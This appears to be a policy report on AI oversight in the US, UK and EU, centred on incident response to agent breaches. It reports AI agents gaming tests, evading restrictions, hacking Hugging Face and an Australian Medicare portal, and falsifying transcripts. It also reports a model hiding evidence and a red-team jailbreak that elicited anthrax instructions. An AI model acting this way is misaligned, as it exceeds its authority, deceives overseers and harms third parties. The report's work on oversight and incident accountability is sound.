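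Public information about the charter comes mainly from press reports. According to Hindustan Times, it directs the members to examine risks to finance, energy, transportation, agriculture, emergency services, biosecurity and the water supply. Their report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, is to cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation. Counting 120 days from the announcement, the report would be due on February 1, 2027. However, *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) counts from the charter's adoption on October 15, which makes February 12 more likely.

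The charter also raises the question of whether the law should require developers to tell the government about breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass safeguards. The task force's leaders have already spoken as if such a duty existed. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that after Anthropic's visa application incident, the task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", as Stan reports, but they did not name a penalty.

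They may have more influence than the charter suggests, because each official keeps the powers of his own office. Ferguson's agency can sue over unfair business practices, and Hegseth can end contracts. Kupor told CNBC that officials would not "just sit around" until companies said they had done their work. He imagined auditors who report to boards while the government can still check compliance and take enforcement action, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. But officials need to see the evidence behind a private audit to check it, and the accord doesn't require companies to share that evidence.

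Clayton, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, has cited its approach to risk and the Federal Reserve's as models for AI. He may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). The comparison with finance would support more government power than the administration has so far wanted, because Congress gave both regulators the power to demand records and punish firms.

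Among Democrats, Representative Lori Trahan said that the task force lacked a durable strategy with congressional authorization, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or mainly publicity. The task force's members answer only to Trump and Wiles, who can decide whether anyone else reads the report.

In a December 2025 defense law, Congress created an AI Futures Steering Committee under the Secretary of Defense to analyze AI risks and foreign progress in AI, among other duties. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), a summary in a database of AI laws, the committee must meet every quarter and report to Congress by January 31, 2027. The committee is mainly for the military's own planning, but Congress is entitled to its report regardless of what the White House does with the task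 force's report.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department had meanwhile designated Anthropic, one of the companies the White House was courting, as a supply chain risk. The designation is meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of defense systems, and was in addition to Trump's February order that agencies stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic was contesting the designation in June, according to Your AI Reference's *Trump signs AI security order requiring voluntary 30-day government review* (2026), a post on a small reference site.

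Other parts of the government continued working with Anthropic. The Commerce center kept its testing partnership, the White House invited the company to the August meetings on the framework, and Trump signed the accord with it in September. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, since the government can refuse to buy a product and still want to know how dangerous it is.

The dispute complicates the June order because the NSA belongs to the Defense Department. To take part, Anthropic would have to show its most capable unreleased models to the department that had called it a security risk. The post from Your AI Reference suggests the two sides could continue their dispute through the benchmark. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but a company lawyer would be right to ask whether the NSA could pass its test results to the Pentagon's contract officials.

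The order provides for limits on how the government uses a model and what it discloses. These could easily include a rule against using safety tests in purchasing disputes. If the August framework contains such a rule, publishing it would reassure Anthropic and other developers, since any of them might later disagree with the Pentagon. Having the Commerce center receive the models would also help, though the center has had its own trouble with the White House.

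### Secrecy and executive control

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. If developers knew the tasks, they could train a model to do badly on them or to score just below the threshold. An attacker could use the results to decide which company's model to steal. The NSA may also want to test models on unpatched software flaws, and publishing those flaws would help attackers. Confidentiality also makes it easier for a company to hand over a valuable product weeks before its competitors see it.

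The main argument for executive control is speed. Officials can revise a benchmark whenever models improve, while Congress might take years to change a threshold in a statute. Cooley notes that the agencies have to maintain the benchmark as well as develop it, presumably so that it keeps up with the most advanced models. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026) values the "early look" at powerful models that the government gets without a licensing system. Supporters can also argue that a President who makes the final decision is easier to hold responsible than a dozen agencies that share it.

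That last argument works only if voters can find out what the President decided. The advocacy groups behind the September letter object to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models. If officials asked a company to delay a release, or treated a favored company leniently, the public might never know. Congress's intelligence committees provide a real check because they can examine the NSA's classified work, especially once Democrats take control in January. But the order does not require the NSA to report to Congress on the models it tests, so the committees will have to know what to ask for.

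Ropes & Gray highlights the choice of the NSA, an intelligence agency, over a civilian body such as NIST. The NSA knows more about hacking, but it also breaks into foreign networks, and a model that finds new software flaws is useful for that work as well as for defense. If the NSA discovered such flaws while testing a developer's model, the order does not specify whether it should send them to the Treasury clearinghouse for patching or keep some for its own operations.

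The choice of trusted partners could also create hidden unfairness. A bank with early access to a strong model can fix its systems before criminals get anything similar, while a competitor without access has to wait. There may be sensible reasons to choose one bank over another, such as its importance to the payment system, but a bank that was passed over cannot challenge them if it doesn't know a choice was made.

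Treating the benchmark and the framework differently could settle much of this disagreement. The order requires the benchmarking process to be classified, but it does not require the framework to be secret. The White House could keep the test questions secret and still publish rules that would be almost no help to an attacker, such as whom to contact, which agencies may use a model, how partners qualify and how a developer can ask for a retest.

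The White House could also publish each year how many models the NSA had tested, how many were covered and how many developers had delayed a release as a result. Because there are so few frontier developers, competitors might guess whose model was involved. That is a reason to wait a few months before publishing the numbers, but not to withhold them from Congress.

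## Who responds when an AI system causes harm

The June order ties government testing to a model's release, but two of the most serious incidents of 2026 began while OpenAI was using its models internally. In June, one of its agents broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. In July, hundreds of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

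A full response to an incident has five steps: detecting it, containing it, notifying those affected, investigating the cause and correcting what went wrong. OpenAI took many of these steps in both cases and mostly decided for itself when to take them.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another. But some tasks were unintentionally impossible, and many of the agents given them looked for ways to cheat. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on an improvised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

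Most of the dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report of August 26 and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Step | Who acted, and how | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 27 | Detection | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI. Staff trace the activity to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop | None apparent |
| July 5–7 | Containment | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal software service. It rebuilds the service, tells the software's maker about the flaw and resumes cyber tests | None apparent |
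| July 11–13 | Attack | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | |
| By July 16 | Detection, containment, notification | Hugging Face stops the intrusion, reports it to law enforcement and tells the public | Only if the breach exposed certain personal data |
| July 19–20 | Detection, containment, notification | After a new alert, OpenAI stops the tests, traces the attack to its own agents and tells Hugging Face | None apparent |
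| July 21 | Notification | OpenAI tells the public | None apparent |
| July 29 to August 26 | Investigation | METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, examine the agents' behavior | None; OpenAI invited them |
| August 26 | Correction | OpenAI publishes its plan of action | None apparent |

OpenAI's best chance to prevent the breach came before it resumed the tests on July 7. The company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One internal team had noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access around May 26. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand that the agents were communicating or why it mattered. The agents got around the new restrictions within about a day. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to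 some of the early signals.

Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing whose model was behind it. Its staff first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on their own computers and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. This suggests that the hospitals, banks and utilities the June order is meant to help should arrange access to a suitable model before an attack.

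The two companies identified the attacker by sharing information. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored online, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI's account of its initial response mentions outside lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike and the affected companies, but no government agency, though OpenAI may have contacted one privately.

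OpenAI set limits on the outside investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company confined it to July 7–13. Wijk and colleagues give the formal scope as June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the records they read were from July 7 or later. The limit on subject was greater than the limit on dates. They studied what the agents did and why, but OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were out of scope, so their findings don't explain why staff let the run continue on June 27.

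Even so, the outsiders changed the explanation of the attack. In its July 21 announcement, OpenAI (2026) had said that the models broke in to obtain test solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. They also found that the agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts evaluated. An investigator who relies on such records needs copies the agents could not have altered.

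Wijk and colleagues knew that harsh treatment might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They say this affected some of their decisions in drafting and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with the power to demand evidence would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

### The Medicare breach

OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. When the agent could not get some of the data, it bypassed restrictions on a Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs much of the timeline of what followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and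 text messages that a minister later tabled in Parliament.

| Australian date in 2026 | Step | Who acted, and how | Who was obliged to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 19 | Access | The agent enters the portal, and nobody notices | Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, had to protect it |
| By August 12 | Detection | OpenAI's security team records the breach after a review of past runs | No one outside OpenAI required the review, as far as is known |
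| September 10 | Notification | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | No one; OpenAI could decide whether to report |
| September 11–15 | Containment | Services Australia finds the email, starts to secure the portal, confirms the flaw and tells the national cyber intelligence agency | Services Australia, as operator |
| About September 19 | Notification | The Prime Minister's office and national cyber officials learn of the breach | Government agencies |
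| September 24 | Notification | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | The government, politically |
| October 6 | Investigation | An OpenAI executive answers questions from a parliamentary committee | OpenAI, politically |

The usual figure for OpenAI's delay is 84 days, as in TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. It runs from June 18, the US date of the breach, to September 10, the Australian date of the email. Using Australian dates for both, the delay was 83 days.

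Neither OpenAI nor the government knew about the breach for the first 54 of those days, and OpenAI knew for the other 29 but had not told the government. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have shortened the delay only to 57 days. Shortening it further would have required OpenAI to review its agents' work sooner or Services Australia to detect the intrusion itself. Albanese said the government's investigation would examine why its systems had not done so.

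OpenAI's 29-day delay in notifying Services Australia is harder to excuse. OpenAI had been searching billions of runs, and it reasonably needed some time to confirm what it found. But when it published its Hugging Face report on August 26, its security team had known about the Medicare breach for two weeks. OpenAI promised in that report to clarify who decides when to notify affected parties, but it took another 15 days to email Services Australia.

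OpenAI also chose a poor channel, an email that staff at Services Australia did not see for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. About a week before the email, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It is unclear whether Altman knew of the breach at the time.

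White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized to members of Parliament and described new internal measures. Altman did not appear, which Pearlman (2026) treats as a way for the company to avoid some of the scrutiny in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

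Head Topics reported that the breach broke no current Australian law. The federal police did not open an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government has since accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It plans mandatory, time-bound incident reporting and a regulator that can evaluate models and impose large penalties. Companies that report promptly should receive some protection from those penalties.

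Australia is also considering making it a crime for a company to develop a model that does harm if the company fails to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, a Romanian report citing the BBC. This would directly address the problem that no person intended the break-in. Courts would still have to decide what steps were reasonable for a kind of failure that few people had seen before.

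### What US law required

No general federal law required OpenAI to report either breach. Most American rules on cyber incidents require the victim to report. State breach laws require a company to notify people whose personal data it has exposed. Securities rules require publicly traded companies to disclose serious incidents, but neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face was publicly traded in July. Congress passed a law in 2022 to make operators of critical infrastructure report major attacks on their systems to CISA within 72 hours. These rules made sense when the attacker was a criminal who would never file a report, but they work poorly when the attacker is a developer's own system and the developer has the best records of what happened.

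California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act comes closest to filling the gap. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to warn an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and neither breach seems to qualify on those grounds. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but it excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it. The falsified transcripts might count, though OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applies because everything happened during a test. A regulator could respond that ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not deception. The public may never learn whether OpenAI filed a report, because the law exempts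 such reports from public records requests.

OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's Parliament that reporting such incidents was currently voluntary and that they would welcome a duty to report, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, a Czech report citing Reuters. A common rule would help companies that report promptly, because they may now get bad publicity that more secretive competitors avoid.

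Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed incidents in 2026. A duty to report only hacking would cover the break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models but might leave out Anthropic's visa applications. A duty to report only physical injury would probably leave out both the break-ins and the visa applications.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broader system, in which developers would report near misses as well as actual harm to the government, independent experts and other participating developers. Under such a system, OpenAI might have reported the July 5 discovery, and its competitors could have checked their own test environments that week. The paper names five existing US bodies that could receive reports, including the Commerce center, the Federal Trade Commission and the National Security Council, and suggests that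 different agencies might receive different kinds of information. That makes sense for specialist analysis, but a company in an emergency should have one address to write to, as the unread email in Australia shows.

### Who can demand evidence

The Federal Trade Commission, Congress and the Justice Department can demand records from developers, within limits, while METR, Redwood and the Commerce center can only ask for them.

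The Federal Trade Commission is investigating AI companies. It can demand documents and testimony, and its settlements often bind a company to years of outside checks, so its investigation of past harm could help prevent more. If a developer told customers that its test environment was secure, knowing it was not, the commission could treat the claim as deceptive. Careless testing is a harder case because the direct victims of these two breaches were a company and a government agency, not consumers. The commission also generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of the law against unfair practices. Its chairman's role in the Super Intelligence Force may also make it harder for him to take a tougher line than the White House.

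Congressional inquiries can be broader, because a committee does not have to show that anyone broke the law. It could ask OpenAI who decided on June 27 to continue the run, and ask CISA when it first heard of the breach. A committee usually needs the majority's support to issue a subpoena. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the new Democratic majorities will investigate AI companies. Hearings could also turn into fights over the companies' ties to Trump, which would reveal little about why the alerts failed. In Australia, a senator's request led to the release of the emails that established the Medicare timeline, but these were government records and did not show what OpenAI's staff had told one another.

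The Justice Department can use grand juries to obtain evidence of crimes. On October 13, it created the Super Intelligence Task Force to organize that work. Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, two senior officials under the Attorney General, lead it. According to the National Law Review, the task force is supposed to coordinate enforcement, keep offices from interfering with one another's cases, and recommend priorities. It will also write guidance on prosecuting AI-related conduct and evaluating companies' compliance measures.

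Coordination would help if prosecutors in several districts opened cases about the same AI agents. The task force can ask offices to notify it when they seek to open an AI investigation and again before they file charges. The National Law Review finds no requirement for separate approval, but expects the notifications to slow investigations.

Prosecutors would also have trouble proving intent. The main federal hacking law punishes people who knowingly or intentionally access a computer without authorization, and OpenAI says it did not intend its agents to do so. The case might be different for a company that ignored repeated warnings, but prosecutors would still have to prove that someone had the required state of mind. The department's compliance guidance may be more useful in such cases, because companies that expect prosecutors to examine how they handled alerts have a reason to keep good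 records and stop suspicious runs sooner.

In the week before the Hugging Face breach, prevention depended on OpenAI's staff, because none of these bodies could have stopped it unless OpenAI had told them about the July 5 discovery. The company now plans to set severity levels that trigger escalation and to specify who can pause a run, isolate a system or approve its restart. These are sensible corrections, but OpenAI will decide whether they have worked.

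### CNAS's plan and the two breaches

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, made several recommendations on incident response that the two breaches tested.

They wanted AI companies to help update CISA's playbooks, which guide federal agencies through cyber incidents. The updated playbooks would define an AI incident and distinguish attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, and failures or misuse that endanger critical infrastructure or national security. The Hugging Face breach fits the second category only if an attack doesn't require a human attacker, and the definition should probably make that explicit. A playbook would be most useful in a case like Medicare, because the person who opens the email could look up whom to call. That might have saved most of the nine days, but it would not have shortened the 83 days before them.

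Egan and colleagues also supported a center where companies and infrastructure operators would share information about threats, and said AI developers should belong to it. Such a center might have helped after July 16. Hugging Face's investigation found the name of an OpenAI server, and sharing it quickly might have identified the source before July 20. This would have been too late for Hugging Face, but OpenAI's agents carried out another serious attack on OpenAI's own systems on July 19. Sharing also needs legal protection, and the main law that provided it had lapsed on September 30, 2025.

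Their case for regular exercises is good, but the scenarios would need to change. OpenAI, Microsoft, the FBI and the National Security Agency took part in an exercise that CISA's cyber defense group ran in June 2024. Two years later, OpenAI's on-call staff saw agents using an improvised message board and advised that the test could continue. A better exercise for a developer would start with an ambiguous alert from its own test and have staff work out who has the authority to stop the test.

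The most important recommendation is an AI Security Review Board with full-time members and subpoena power. It would improve on the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacks from 2022 until the Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025. That board called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" after Chinese hackers got into government email. But it completed only three major investigations, had part-time members and relied on companies to cooperate.

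An AI board with subpoena power could have asked why OpenAI resumed its tests on July 7 and why it waited 29 days to tell Australia. The board could also have chosen its own dates and questions, and offered companies protection from liability for what they disclosed. Congress would have to grant that power, since a president cannot create it by executive order.

The board would need strict rules on conflicts of interest because Egan and colleagues want some of its members to come from the private sector, as on the earlier board. CrowdStrike helped supply members for that board and also advised OpenAI on the Hugging Face breach, so it could not have helped judge OpenAI's response fairly.

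Speed is another difficulty. The earlier board took almost a year to report on Microsoft, while Wijk and colleagues published four weeks after they first arrived at OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, because investigators may have to trace the behavior back to particular training runs and check whether the planned fixes would work. Narrower inquiries could establish the basic facts sooner. A board could combine the two by requiring the developer to preserve its records immediately, sending in technical investigators for a quick report, and taking longer to examine the company's decisions.

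Finally, Egan and colleagues urge the United States to work with allies and rivals on incident response, including through talks with China among officials, academics and companies. They cite a treaty on assistance after nuclear accidents, which the United States and the Soviet Union joined after Chernobyl. A companion treaty on early notification would be a closer model for the Medicare breach, because Australia mostly needed earlier warning. Both treaties bind governments, so the United States could pass on a warning only if a developer had given it one first.

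## How the United Kingdom and the European Union assigned the job

The European Union requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, while the United Kingdom relies on them to do so voluntarily. Britain built one of the world's largest government testing teams but gave it no legal power over companies. The EU passed the AI Act, which carries large fines, and made the European Commission, its executive arm, responsible for enforcing the law against developers of general-purpose models. The Commission's enforcement team is smaller than the British testing team and gained its powers only in August 2026.

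### Britain's institute

Rishi Sunak's government announced the Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023 and initially gave it £100 million. That November, the government turned the taskforce's research team into the AI Safety Institute (AISI). The taskforce's other jobs, looking for uses of AI in public services and working to strengthen the country's AI capabilities, stayed with policy officials in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute belonged to the same department, so one minister oversaw both, but the institute's testers were no longer in the unit that promoted the technology.

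*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for the institute, says that it "is not a regulator" and "will not hold responsibility for any release decisions". It would also not declare any system safe, because evaluations may miss some of what a model can do. Ministers still saw good reason for the government to test models, because developers were testing their own to no common standard, outsiders could not verify the results, and national security tests need sensitive knowledge that only governments have.

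Loss of control was one of the institute's four original priorities, along with misuse, effects on society, and the security of AI systems. Its staff were to test whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself, or adapt to their attempts to intervene. The Commerce center's current mandate includes no equivalent work.

In February 2025, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team that would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse, and said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change. That was a fair description of the weapons and hacking tests, but the founding paper had listed biased outputs and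 discrimination among the things to evaluate.

The government scrapped Kyle's old department in July 2026 and moved AI policy to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). The government page for the AI Security Institute (AISI) now lists it as part of the Cabinet Office too. American and British testers have both moved closer to the head of government this year, with different results so far. Officials reportedly told the Commerce center to stop publishing model assessments, while Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked AISI to publish a letter in which it had briefed him on the growing risks, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The institute's directors published it on November 30 as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*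 (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). No statute protects the institute's right to publish, and a later prime minister could prefer that it stay silent.

### Money and access

AISI had roughly 100 employees and £360 million of government backing in May 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. That money would last about six years at the roughly £60 million ($80 million) a year implied by the Associated Press comparison with the Commerce center. In October the government promised another £120 million, plus £100 million for a separate laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

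The institute cannot buy access to unreleased models and has depended on developers' goodwill since 2023, when leading companies pledged to give the taskforce priority access. This arrangement worked well for almost three years. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and withheld it from the public, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing.

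In September, however, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until the US government had examined them. That month AISI confirmed that no organization outside the United States had Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. On October 12, after weeks of talks with Washington and the developers, AI Minister Kanishka Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, though he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

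"When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed," Narayan said of the access, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. His caution is justified, because a developer that wants AISI's help might still withhold a model if the developer's own government objects, and Britain has no legal power to overrule either of them.

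### What the institute finds and publishes

One of AISI's teams tests safeguards by attacking them. In a demonstration for the *New York Times*, four experts asked a chatbot what they would need to make anthrax. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts until it produced a list of equipment and step-by-step instructions. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The team members are specialists with their own tools, so their time does not show how long an ordinary criminal would need, and a detailed recipe may still contain errors that only a weapons scientist would notice. But the attacks do reveal specific weaknesses, and the team's leader, Xander Davies, said that companies try to fix them and report back.

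The institute also measures what models can do with their safeguards reduced. In its best-documented test of 2026, it and the Commerce center jointly evaluated Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which completed a 32-step attack on a simulated network in one of ten attempts. The two institutes published their results on July 23, giving companies and agencies four days to prepare before Moonshot AI's self-imposed deadline for publishing the model's weights. If the results had been much worse, AISI could have asked Moonshot to wait, but it could not have ordered a delay.

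Other tests give a model a task and see what else it does. In one, Mythos reportedly tried to install malicious software, invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and rewrote files to hide the evidence, all without specific instructions. Researchers stopped the test after about an hour, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI Systems*. The June US order does not call for this kind of test.

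AISI published its first findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release and building test tools that safety nonprofits now use. They also warn that its way of working, which depends on early access, has been under threat. This record is strong evidence that a voluntary tester can be useful, but weaker evidence that companies will cooperate when a finding would prevent a major release.

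### What the EU can require

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Most of the relevant "providers", as the law calls these companies, are the developers already discussed. All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The strictest duties apply to the most advanced models, which the law describes as posing "systemic risk". Their developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building one, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the policy, explained in November that they must also have outside experts test very capable models and keep monitoring them after release.

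The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists weapons, hacking, loss of control, manipulation and threats to fundamental rights among the risks that these developers must address. The Commission's AI Office supervises how they handle all of these risks. It would therefore be responsible for a model that combines hacking skill with knowledge of chemical plants, whereas under the American scheme of 2024 such a model could have been clearly assigned to neither of two lead agencies.

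These duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, when it gained four main powers.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | Request documents and answers from a developer | Wrong, incomplete or misleading answers can lead to a fine |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model, or appoint independent experts to do it, with access that can include source code | The AI Office must first consult a board of member states. It must need the test to check compliance, because the developer's information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
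| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Request compliance or risk reduction; request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The measure must be necessary and appropriate. For risk reduction, an evaluation must have raised a serious and substantiated concern |
| Fines (Article 101) | Penalize a violation, a refusal to give access or a failure to carry out a measure | The developer must have acted intentionally or negligently, and has a right to be heard |

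A developer that ignores a request for corrective action risks a fine, so these powers are stronger than the word "request" suggests. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million, so one with €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

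The EU allows larger fines for practices that it bans outright. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that since December 2 these have included AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, and that the maximum penalty is 7% of turnover or €35 million. So a company could face a heavier fine for a "nudification" app than for negligently failing to reduce the risk that its model helps someone build a biological weapon. Losing the European market, though, would probably be a greater threat to a large developer than either fine.

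### The scientific panel and the AI Office's staff

The Scientific Panel's 60 independent members advise the AI Office and national authorities, and the Commission can appoint some of them to evaluate a model on its behalf. The panel can also send a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk, which is one of the grounds for an evaluation under Article 92 (as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu), but it cannot order the evaluation itself.

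The alert would help the university biologists in the earlier example, who suspect a model of giving weapons advice. They might persuade the panel, which can formally raise the suspicion with an office that has legal powers. If they work with the developer, they may also be able to use the AI Office's confidential whistleblower tool. In Britain they could call AISI, whose experts might confirm the danger sooner, but the developer would still decide what to do about it.

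The AI Office has limited capacity. The new enforcement team has 38 people, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The two figures may not cover quite the same jobs, but the gap is large. The independent experts can fill some of it, as can the testing that developers must arrange themselves.

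### What enforcement has occurred

So far the Commission has mostly requested information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, with additional questions for developers of the most advanced models, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Scientific Panel met on October 9 to discuss the year's AI incidents. Following the panel's advice, the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their security, outside testing and monitoring. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* calls this an investigation, but it describes a request for information.

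On November 6 the office sent the two companies more specific questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. Virkkunen disclosed this in Lisbon and said that formal investigations could follow, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission has announced no fine or recall under these powers. It prefers informal "technical compliance dialogues", which it has said would continue and perhaps intensify after August 2.

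Virkkunen's account also shows that a reporting duty can achieve little by itself. She said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. Sometimes the companies themselves did not know what their agents were doing. OpenAI did not notice the Medicare breach for 54 days, so no law could have made it report the breach during that time.

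It is also unclear how much of the AI Act applies before a model is on the market. The law generally exempts research, testing and development at that stage, except for tests in real-world conditions. Some legal experts conclude that it does not cover the Hugging Face breach, but a Commission official argued that the rules apply once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* describes the question as unresolved. If the legal experts are right, the EU has much less power over models that cause trouble during internal testing, as several did in 2026.

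### The five tasks in Britain and the EU

| Task | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what is being built | Developers tell AISI voluntarily | Developers must notify the Commission of the most advanced models while developing them |
| Assessing it | AISI tests models before and after release, if it gets access | Developers must assess their models and use outside experts; the AI Office can run its own evaluations |
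| Deciding on its release | The developer decides, and AISI cannot stop it | The developer decides, but the Commission can restrict or recall the model |
| Responding to incidents | Reporting is voluntary; the government plans new duties | Developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office |
| Answering for the result | AISI answers to ministers for its tests; developers have no comparable duty to answer to it | Developers answer to the Commission, and courts can review its fines |

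Britain is starting to fill some of these gaps. Narayan plans to amend a cybersecurity bill to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. AISI will work with a government department and the National Cyber Security Centre on ways to contain AI agents. Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and this should make it clearer which minister is responsible for the government's policy. He has asked companies to be open about risks but cannot yet require them to be.

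### What the international network can do

AISI and the AI Office belong to an international network of government testing bodies, which started work in San Francisco in November 2024. The other members are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that Britain would coordinate the network.

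The network mainly helps its members test models in comparable ways. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* explains that the network published a document on best practice after a meeting in Seoul. Comparable testing is worthwhile because a small institute can borrow a method that would have taken it years to develop, and a developer may find it harder to dismiss a result that several countries can reproduce.

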